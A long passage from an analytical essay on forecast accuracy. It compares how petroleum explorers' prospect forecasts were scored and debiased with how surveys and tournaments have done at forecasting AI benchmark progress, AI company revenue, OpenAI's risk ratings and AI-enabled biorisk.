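It is unclear whether the reward caused the improvement. BP did not tie pay to forecasts and relied more on peer reviews and informal networks, yet McMaster and Carragher report that it also improved its record. They conclude that there is no single right approach. Nobody has published a comparison of similar teams with and without the reward.

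Milkov would reward individuals for good forecasts instead. That requires more results than most geologists accumulate, and companies may underestimate how much of a good year is luck. In a survey that Milkov (2019) presented, explorers on average attributed 27% of exploration success to luck. Milkov and Navidi estimated the share at about 39%, based on drilling results.

One way round the shortage is to ask many people about the same wells. Milkov did this in *Forecasting abilities of individual petroleum explorers*, collecting 7,068 answers from 104 explorers about wells that companies had yet to drill. Each explorer is then scored on more wells than they might drill in a career, and nobody scores better because they had easier prospects. But the participants were judging other people's prospects, so their scores may not show how well they would avoid favouring their own.

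### Risk tables and base rates

A risk table replaces part of a geologist's judgement with a written rule. The geologist looks up the kind of evidence available, such as a reservoir seen in a nearby well or one inferred only from seismic data, and reads off a probability. Milkov's 2015 tables cover six conditions, including whether a reservoir is present and whether oil can flow through it.

Tables should make forecasts more consistent, but consistency alone may help less than it seems to. Suppose the true chance of success is 45% and different teams' estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 15 points. The scatter adds about 0.023 to the average Brier score. A table could remove all of it, but if the table always gave 29%, the average Norwegian forecast, its bias would add about 0.026, so the teams would agree with each other but score slightly worse than before.

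A company therefore has to keep calibrating its risk tables against drilled wells. Milkov supports using the tables mainly with research from other fields, where simple rules often matched or beat expert judgement. There seems to be no published trial comparing exploration teams that used tables with teams that did not.

Base rates offer a similar, external check. After finding that Lundin Petroleum's forecasts had ignored the Norwegian record, Milkov proposed that explorers learn the relevant success rates and discovery sizes, and that managers test whole portfolios against them. Suppose a company plans 20 wells with an average estimated chance of success of 29%, in an area where 45% of comparable wells have succeeded. It is forecasting about six discoveries, while the past success rate would give about nine. The manager should ask what makes these prospects worse than the earlier ones,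 and raise the forecasts if nobody has a good answer.

Using the historical success rate would have helped Lundin, whose own forecasts scored worse. But Milkov made that comparison afterwards, when it was clear which rate had applied. Peel and Brooks advise using past success rates only when the old and new prospects belong to the same play and look similar in the available data.

Outdated base rates can also mislead forecasters. According to Westwood, the geological success rate in Norway rose from 44% in the 1990s to 51% in the 2010s, while the commercial success rate fell from 27% to 22%. The median discovery shrank from 30 million barrels of oil equivalent to 19 million over the same period. A team that still relied on the 1990s record in the 2010s would have underestimated its chance of geological success by about seven percentage points and overestimated the typical discovery size by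 a factor of about 1.6.

If every prospect were given the base rate, the forecasts would no longer distinguish better prospects from worse ones. The manager can instead correct the average forecast and keep the differences between prospects, provided those differences have predicted results in the past.

### Calibration training

In 1976 Capen, one of the engineers who had described the winner's curse, used an estimation exercise to show the industry that its professionals set their ranges too narrow. Trainers have used much the same exercise ever since. For each of several quantities they do not know, such as a country's daily oil imports, participants give a low and a high figure that they are 80% sure the answer lies between. When they check the answers, most people find that far fewer fall inside their ranges than the eight out of ten they expected.

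*Efficacy of Bias Awareness in Debiasing Oil and Gas Judgments* (Welsh, Begg and Bratvold, 2007) tested 51 final-year petroleum engineering students before and after three hours of lectures. The average number of correct answers that fell inside the students' ranges rose from 2.6 out of ten to 4.7. A group of industry professionals had scored 4.2 on the same questions. The training had some effect, but the students were still far from the eight expected of well-calibrated ranges. The design was also weak, because there was no untrained group and the second test repeated the same questions straight after the lectures. The lectures had no detectable effect on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number just mentioned.

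Welsh and colleagues also noted that most industry courses teach that making a best guess first narrows people's ranges, whereas an experiment had found that it widens them. Consultants run these courses for clients, so there is little published evidence of whether they work.

A later experiment added a comparison group. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, gave 54 current and recent petroleum students a general-knowledge test and divided them into two groups with similar results. One group received personal feedback, including a chart of their ranges against the true answers. On general-knowledge questions, the share of their ranges that contained the true answer rose from 42% to 59%, while the other group's share did not change significantly. On petroleum questions, the share was about 50% for both groups.

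The students seem not to have applied the lesson to their own subject. This is uncertain because 72% of the comparison group had already taken a course on calibration, against 40% of the trained group. Babadimas and colleagues also moved two people who failed a quiz on the feedback into the comparison group. Both could have hidden a modest benefit. Still, we cannot assume that a course using general-knowledge questions will improve forecasts of reservoir thickness.

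The evidence that training has lasting effects comes from outside the oil industry. *Debiasing Decisions* reports two experiments in which a single session with a computer game or a video had medium to large effects, and later work describes the effects as long-lasting. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, by Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, reports a benefit among working professionals. These studies measured biases such as seeking out evidence for what one already believes, but did not measure how wide people made their ranges.

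*Developing expert political judgment* (2016), which covers four years of geopolitical tournaments, is the closest test of forecasting itself. Forecasters with under an hour of training had Brier scores 6–11% better than an untrained group's. They could practise on many questions that resolved fairly soon. An explorer may wait years for one result, so the effect of the same training might wear off before it could help.

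Explorers may also misjudge which biases they have. In *Bias and uncertainty*, which summarises feedback from an industry course, 77% of participants named anchoring as a common bias and only 44% named overconfidence, yet lookbacks almost everywhere find ranges that are too narrow, which is a sign of overconfidence.

### Learning from dry holes

A dry hole shows that at least one condition failed, and knowing which one could improve the next forecast in the same area. Companies often decide this by expert judgement, which can vary between teams. *Turning dry holes from disasters to exploration wisdom* proposes a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions that starts with the easiest to answer. The first is whether a reservoir is present, because rock samples and measurements from almost any well will show this. Traces of oil can show that oil once passed through. Few wells directly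 test the seal at the side of a trap, so the analyst concludes that it failed only after ruling out everything else.

The tree records only one cause, so if both the reservoir and the source rock are missing, it records a missing reservoir. This simplifies the statistics but also distorts them. An example is a set of 100 prospects like Lantern, with a simplified tree that checks the reservoir first, then source and migration, and finally the trap.

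| Condition | Failures forecast | Actual failures | Failures the tree records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Source and migration | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Trap and seal | 50 | 50 | 30 |

The forecasts were perfect, but the tree records only 30 trap failures because the other 20 bad traps were in wells that had already failed for another reason. A company that took the last column at face value would wrongly raise the trap probability from 0.5 to 0.7, and Lantern's chance of success from 30% to 42%. Recording every condition that the well tested avoids this error but, according to the paper, is more cumbersome.

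The paper demonstrates the tree on a dry well that Anadarko drilled off New Zealand. It does not test whether teams that use the tree make better forecasts. Amoco's review is better evidence for post-drill analysis in general, because it found a specific error, a faulty depth conversion, and the company changed its method. Such errors are probably easier to correct than a general tendency to be too optimistic.

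### Multiplying by a correction factor

The quickest way to correct biased forecasts is to multiply every new one by the same number. If discoveries have averaged half their forecast size, a manager can halve the new forecasts. This corrects the average but adds no information about which prospects are better.

Suppose a company drills 100 wells, having given half of them a 20% chance of success and the other half a 40% chance. In the first group 35% succeed, and in the second 55% do. The average forecast was 30% and the success rate was 45%, so the company multiplies every forecast by 1.5.

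| | Original forecasts | After multiplying by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier group (35% succeed) | 20% | 30% |
| Safer group (55% succeed) | 40% | 60% |
| Average forecast | 30% | 45% |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.24 |

All of the improvement comes from reliability. Resolution stays the same because the factor moves no wells from one group to the other, so a manager who can afford only 50 wells would choose the same 50 as before. The method also fails for high probabilities, since it would turn a 70% chance into 105%.

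Multiplying every forecast by the same correction factor can make some forecasts worse. Suppose a company has the fault that Otis and Harper described, and gives a 20% chance of success to prospects that succeed 10% of the time and a 40% chance to those that succeed 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the average forecast is 30% and the average success rate is 35%, so correcting the average means multiplying every forecast by about 1.17. This raises the forecast for the riskier prospects from 20% to 23%, further from their actual success rate of 10%.

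Widening everyone's ranges by the same factor can correct average coverage but leave individual forecasters miscalibrated. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) describes a 1969 experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, in which only a third of the true values fell inside ranges that should have held half. Alpert and Raiffa warned against just telling everyone to widen their ranges, because the error varied so much between people and questions. If one geologist's 80% ranges are the right width and another's are a third as wide as they should be, doubling both would bring average coverage to 80%, but the first geologist's ranges would then hold 99% of outcomes and the second's only 61%.

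In practice, forecasters reacted to the correction, contrary to what all of this assumes. Rose and Citron write in *The "Prospector Myth" vs. Systematic Management of Exploration Portfolios* that headquarters managers routinely cut prospect values by half or more because past forecasts had been too high. Explorers became good at detecting these cuts and produced numbers large enough to survive them. Other companies set engineers against geologists or demanded a higher rate of return, but AAPG Explorer's *Myth of the Prospector Lingers* describes these measures as also ineffective.

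Suppose a team expects 100 million barrels from prospects that hold 50 million. The manager halves the estimate and gets it right. The next year, for prospects that also hold 50 million, the team submits 200 million, which the manager halves to 100 million. A lookback on the submitted numbers now shows an overestimate by a factor of four instead of two, so the manager starts dividing by four, and the team has a reason to inflate again.

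The damage is worse if only some teams inflate their estimates to offset the halving. Suppose one team submits its true estimate of 80 million barrels, and another submits 120 million for a prospect it believes holds 60 million. After halving, the figures are 40 million and 60 million, so the company drills the smaller prospect first. The correction has reduced resolution, because the forecasts now rank the two prospects in the wrong order.

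A correction is safer if the company keeps the original forecast, applies the adjustment separately and scores people on what they first wrote. Inflating a forecast would then not improve a forecaster's score, though forecasters might still do it to get a well drilled. Rose and Citron say this gaming of forecasts lasted so long partly because records were poor. Almost no one systematically compared predictions with results, so nobody faced consequences.

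### Better forecasts or easier wells

Most of the evidence that companies improved compares results before and after a change. The commercial success rate at BP and Amoco rose steeply, but over the same period they gave up most of their high-risk drilling. That shift can raise the success rate even if forecasting gets no better. If risky wells succeed 10% of the time and safer ones 50%, cutting the share of risky wells from 60% to 10% raises the overall success rate from 26% to 46%.

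The companies measured also changed. McMaster and Carragher's chart of success rates uses wells from BP up to 1990, from BP and Amoco until 1998, and from the merged company after that. Their paper also mentions better seismic processing and withdrawals from unpromising countries and basins. *Exxon's approach to improving exploration results* similarly reports higher success rates and lower costs over ten years in which the company ranked the world's basins and concentrated on the best. These results don't show whether Exxon's stated probabilities became more accurate, though the strategy may have been excellent management.

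Measured accuracy can also improve because the prospects are easier to forecast. Westwood found more serious overestimates in frontier areas, so a company that moved its drilling to well-known areas could expect smaller volume errors even if its staff made forecasts the same way as before.

Rudolph and Goulding found that ExxonMobil's wildcats had a 10–15% higher success rate when the company had three-dimensional seismic data. If geologists do not raise their stated chances of success to match, better data makes them look more pessimistic. Some of the lack of progress that Milkov reports could therefore be because forecasters improved while the success rates they were predicting kept changing. This would not explain the overestimated volumes, since better images of a trap should make its size easier to estimate.

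Companies also tend to introduce reviews after a bad year, and bad years are partly bad luck. Suppose many companies each drill 20 wells with a true 30% chance of success, and those that make three discoveries or fewer set up a review team. About 11% of companies will do so, after an average of 2.6 discoveries. If they drill another 20 wells the next year, they will average six discoveries even if the reviews have no effect. This regression to the mean is a poor explanation for Amoco, which had three bad years in a row with many wells in each, but it could account for much of the improvement at a smaller company that reacted to a single year.

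A company could avoid most of these problems by recording two forecasts for every well, the technical team's estimate before review and the final figure after it. Both would be based on the same prospect and seismic data and compared with the same result. Suppose reviewers typically raise the stated chance of success from 30% to 40% when the true chance is 45%. Showing reliably that the second forecast was better would take about 190 wells, by the method used earlier. Most companies would have too few wells, but the largest would have enough, as would a regulator that collected both forecasts. The comparison would still miss any benefit from wells that reviewers persuaded the company not to drill.

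## How surveys and tournaments have done at forecasting AI capabilities

A forecast about an AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, costs almost nothing to make and can usually be checked within a year or two. Petroleum explorers wait longer and pay far more for each result. Even so, AI forecasters have a more limited track record, because systematic scoring began only around 2021 and most of the questions since then depend on how fast one technology, the large language model, improved.

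From 2021 to 2023 the machine-learning researcher Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) both guessed too low. The superforecasters missed by the widest margins, while Steinhardt and the crowd at the forecasting website Metaculus were best calibrated. The machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters had not.

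Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 111 Metaculus questions about AI, of which 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023. It found that benchmark scores rose faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than forecast. An analysis of 64 earlier Metaculus questions, from July 2021, had found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress too soon.

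Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 for its yes-or-no AI forecasts and rejected a claim that this was close to chance. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is worse. But if 30% of the questions had turned out "yes", always answering 30% would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the crowd. Unless the base rate is known, the score is therefore weak evidence that the crowd could tell which events were more likely to happen. Metaculus reported better results on questions with numerical answers.

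### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks, and 38 of the questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four results in AI.

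| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each figure in these averages is presumably the probability forecasters gave to a result at least as good, or as early, as the actual one. Calibrated forecasters underestimate progress as often as they overestimate it, so their figures should average about 50% over many questions, not 100%.

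If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about once in 25. But all four depend on the progress of language models. If they were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single question, and the odds would be about one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. The actual odds are somewhere between those two cases.

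The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes superforecasters and experts as about equally accurate across the 38 questions, despite the superforecasters' caution about AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate.

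Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assuming no change and continuing the current trend. This result covers all 38 questions, so it is not evidence that trend lines are the best way to forecast AI. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark.

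Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than the 0.18 standard deviations that separated the most and least accurate groups of participants. Even so, the medians did not beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk, so it did not show whose long-term estimates to trust.

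### A good year for benchmark forecasts

The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with the survey's organisers. The last column below is the median respondent's forecast increase divided by the actual increase.

| | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast increase ÷ actual increase |
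|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

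Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. This is a much better record than the 2022 tournament's, though forecasters had to predict only one year ahead instead of two or three.

The FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best known score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other in the combined median. The 24% score was also OpenAI's own measurement, while the eventual result of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%.

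The RE-Bench outcome is also uncertain because the score of 1.13 belongs to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which evaluators had run on only five of the seven tasks, and they had not tested two rival models that might have done better. Some respondents had forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on the seven tasks, apparently without checking that limit.

Respondents gave two main reasons for their low Cybench forecasts. Some judged the tasks to be hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a security test because such scores would attract scrutiny. The second group was forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what their models could do.

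The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, still 28% too low. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, faster than before, so respondents who extended past growth also underestimated it.

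The survey's respondents made the opposite error about public opinion. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The respondents knew a great deal about AI and probably overestimated how much other people were thinking about it.

### Three forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. At the time, the company rated each of four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical under its Preparedness Framework.

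| Change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Happened | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Happened | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Happened | 0.1225 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Annulled | – |

Without the annulled question, the forecasts implied an expected total of 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.65 = 1.55 increases, and there were three. If the questions were independent, the chance of all three increases happening was 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65, or about 12%. The Brier score, which is the average squared error, was about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question.

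Three questions were too few to show that respondents underestimated the risks. All three resolved as increases, but this would happen 12% of the time even if the forecasters were calibrated. The opposite extreme, no increases, would happen 10% of the time, so no result could have met the usual 5% standard for suspecting bias. By the formula used earlier for wells, it would take about 57 independent questions to distinguish an average forecast of 52% from a true rate of 70%.

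The three outcomes also probably weren't independent, since faster progress would tend to raise all three ratings, and so would more caution at OpenAI. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all three happening would have been 30%, the same as for the least likely one.

The persuasion question was annulled because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecast. If OpenAI had kept the category and raised its rating, all four ratings would have increased, a result with less than a 5% chance. If it had kept the category and left the rating alone, three of the four would have increased, and the chance of three or more was 28%. How strong the evidence looks therefore depends on an administrative decision, much as a lookback on a few wells can depend on whether the analyst excludes one with mechanical trouble.

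Biology accounts for 63% of the total squared error. Many respondents had doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help in creating a biological or similar threat. Epoch AI says they were wrong and cites another study in which forecasters drastically underestimated such help. However, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology only as a precaution, so respondents could have been right about the model's effect on novices and still lost points.

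### The expert panel and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people who work in technology, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute has compared forecasts with results for several questions, but it does not appear to have published an overall accuracy score for the panel.

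Todd, a member of the panel, did the most detailed independent scoring in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which checked 18 months of forecasts by various groups. The table combines some of Todd's comparisons with the institute's own.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
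| Longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

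FrontierMath is the clearest forecasting failure. Todd made the 32% forecast in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, as the AI Digest respondents had expected, and it more than doubled over the next nine months. Todd had not expected 97% until 2030.

The programming result is harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score to reach 33% only by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it almost at once. However, a reader commented under the article that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would score 33% or higher about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently,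 the chance of at least one doing so would be 39%.

Forecasters had to predict the best score by any model. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, for the same reason that the best-looking of several prospects tends to disappoint, and forecasters should have allowed for this. But luck is a poor explanation for later results, since Todd puts the record at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight correct answers out of 15.

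The second row uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert, then estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled that figure before the survey closed. Todd's forecast for the end of the year was 6 hours.

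Forecasts about mathematics missed by the most years. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

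Todd blames two mistakes for many of these low forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the older trend and the faster one. Todd also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal steps. At low scores a doubling is a more natural unit, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

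A forecast midway between two plausible trends can be reasonable. If each trend had a 50% chance, the forecast would be wrong either way, but that wouldn't show bias. It would be an error to keep expecting a slowdown after the faster trend had continued, and Todd reports making better forecasts once this was clear.

Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The project was grading its own scenario, though the result was unfavorable. It later estimated 70–90%, a figure Todd cites. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's figure was about $65 billion. Todd's revenue forecast of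 $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd chose forecasts that seemed worth discussing, rather than a random sample, and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. A full list might include more forecasts that were accurate or too high. For example, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. But Todd's main finding agrees with the panel's own comparisons and with Steinhardt's contests, and Todd's selection includes errors that embarrassed Todd.

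### Ranges that were too narrow, and some that were not

In late 2024, the computer-security researcher Carlini (2024) asked readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many questions, readers had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) found a way to check these ranges before any answer was known.

One question asked what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini plotted readers' 90% confidence ranges and found that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. At least half of the readers would therefore be wrong whatever happened, when only a tenth should be. Any of them could have been certain of being right by answering 0 to 100%. On another question, some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion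 and $500 billion.

One question like this would not prove that people were overconfident in general, since they might have given wider ranges on other questions. But Carlini saw the same pattern across the survey, among both people who expected little from AI and people who expected a great deal. Carlini based these conclusions on how little the ranges overlapped, and had not yet compared the ranges with actual results.

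The AI Digest respondents did much better. They could add an 80% range to each forecast, and Epoch AI counted how many ranges contained the outcome.

| Question | Usable ranges | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
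| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the right share. In the Norwegian regulator's latest study, 58% of the ranges for oil and 47% of those for gas did. But the Norwegian figures come from many separate discoveries, while the 684 benchmark ranges depend on only five outcomes. If the best Cybench score had been 65% instead of 82%, many of the ranges that missed it would have contained it. The survey is therefore good evidence that this group's benchmark ranges were well calibrated for 2025, but much weaker evidence that they would be for another year.

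Only 149 of the 380 people who answered the RE-Bench question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Carlini's readers also had to forecast two to five years ahead, with less to go on than a recent score on a named test. Todd reports that three formal forecasts fell within their stated ranges and two were much too low, but five forecasts are too few to judge by.

### Who took part

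Neither the AI Digest's respondents nor Carlini's represent AI researchers in general. The AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% of its respondents said they had professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Carlini's respondents were readers of a personal website about AI.

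People who follow AI closely and expect fast progress are likely to give higher forecasts, which helped in 2025. This doesn't show that their longer-term views are right. Within the survey, those who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, though the difference could be due to chance. Some people who gave later dates expected benchmark scores to rise just as fast but thought the scores mattered less.

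General forecasting skill has not been enough to predict AI progress accurately either. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so this miss is weak evidence without the other misses.

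Superforecasters may be catching up. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, their median date for a model that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. It is too early to know whether this makes them more accurate.

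### Shared errors

Some experts told Alexander that AI forecasting has no special problem. The best argument for that view is that the many low forecasts may be a few errors counted many times. If AI improves faster than everyone expected for one year, that one shared mistake will make dozens of forecasters too low on dozens of questions.

Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they partly measure the same underlying ability. If forecasting errors on every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the five questions would carry less information than two independent ones. Asking more people does not help, because all their forecasts are scored against the same five outcomes.

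Results from a new year are more informative than extra questions about the same year. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in Steinhardt's contests, in the 2022 tournament and again in 2026, while in 2025 one unusually optimistic group was about right. The repeated misses are the strongest evidence of a real bias, though the periods partly overlap and the same acceleration may have caused several of them. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, so the results should soon show whether a similar group can do as well again.

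### Benchmarks near their ceiling

A percentage score can't exceed 100%, which limits how far a forecast can be too low. The median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified could have been at most 12 points too low, but it would have been 16 points too high if models had made no progress. Faulty questions lower the achievable score further. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, and all the models it had tested had together solved only 87%. A forecaster who underestimates AI progress can therefore look accurate, or even too optimistic, on a benchmark where scores are already near the maximum.

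Once models reach the maximum score on a benchmark, it can no longer separate good forecasts from bad ones. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard but failed the hardest problem. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems got perfect marks the following July. That result doesn't show how much harder an exam they could have managed.

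Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but METR still needs hard enough tasks to measure them. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, forecast the longest software tasks that a model would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time managed about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could manage about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

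That verdict may have been premature. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from then on, close to its long-run pace, it would reach about 32 hours by December, above Cotra's median but inside the range of 15 to 40 hours. The measurement was also very uncertain. METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how much time a person would need for them, so its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains Cotra's whole range. An oil company would have the same difficulty scoring a forecast of a field's size if, after finding oil, it could say only that the field held between 5 and 66 million barrels.

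## A laboratory trial that tested predictions of biological risk

In biology, researchers have checked predictions of AI models' test scores and of how much the models help people. They gave the models a written test that is hard even for virologists, and later ran a laboratory trial to see whether beginners did better work with a model than without one. Forecasters underestimated the models' test scores and overestimated how much the models would help beginners in the laboratory.

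### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated when a large language model (LLM) would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median respondent did not expect this until after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. METR (2026) reports that o3 also outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

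The respondents also estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched the top team of virologists. o3 has met that condition, but the outcome of the risk forecasts is not yet known.

Even at the end of 2028, there will probably be little evidence about which estimate is more accurate. A year without such an epidemic has a 99.7% chance under the lower estimate and a 98.5% chance under the higher one. An analyst would need about 200 such years to reject an annual risk of 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level. An epidemic would be stronger evidence, because it is five times as likely under the higher estimate, but investigators might not be able to tell whether people had caused it, let alone whether a model had helped them.

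Safeguards make the forecast even harder to score, because they may prevent the epidemic that would have tested it. Experts in the survey considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, but at 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

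### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The closest AI counterpart to a drilled well is a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. It had a fixed date, a defined measure of success and forecasts that people recorded before they knew the result. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer.

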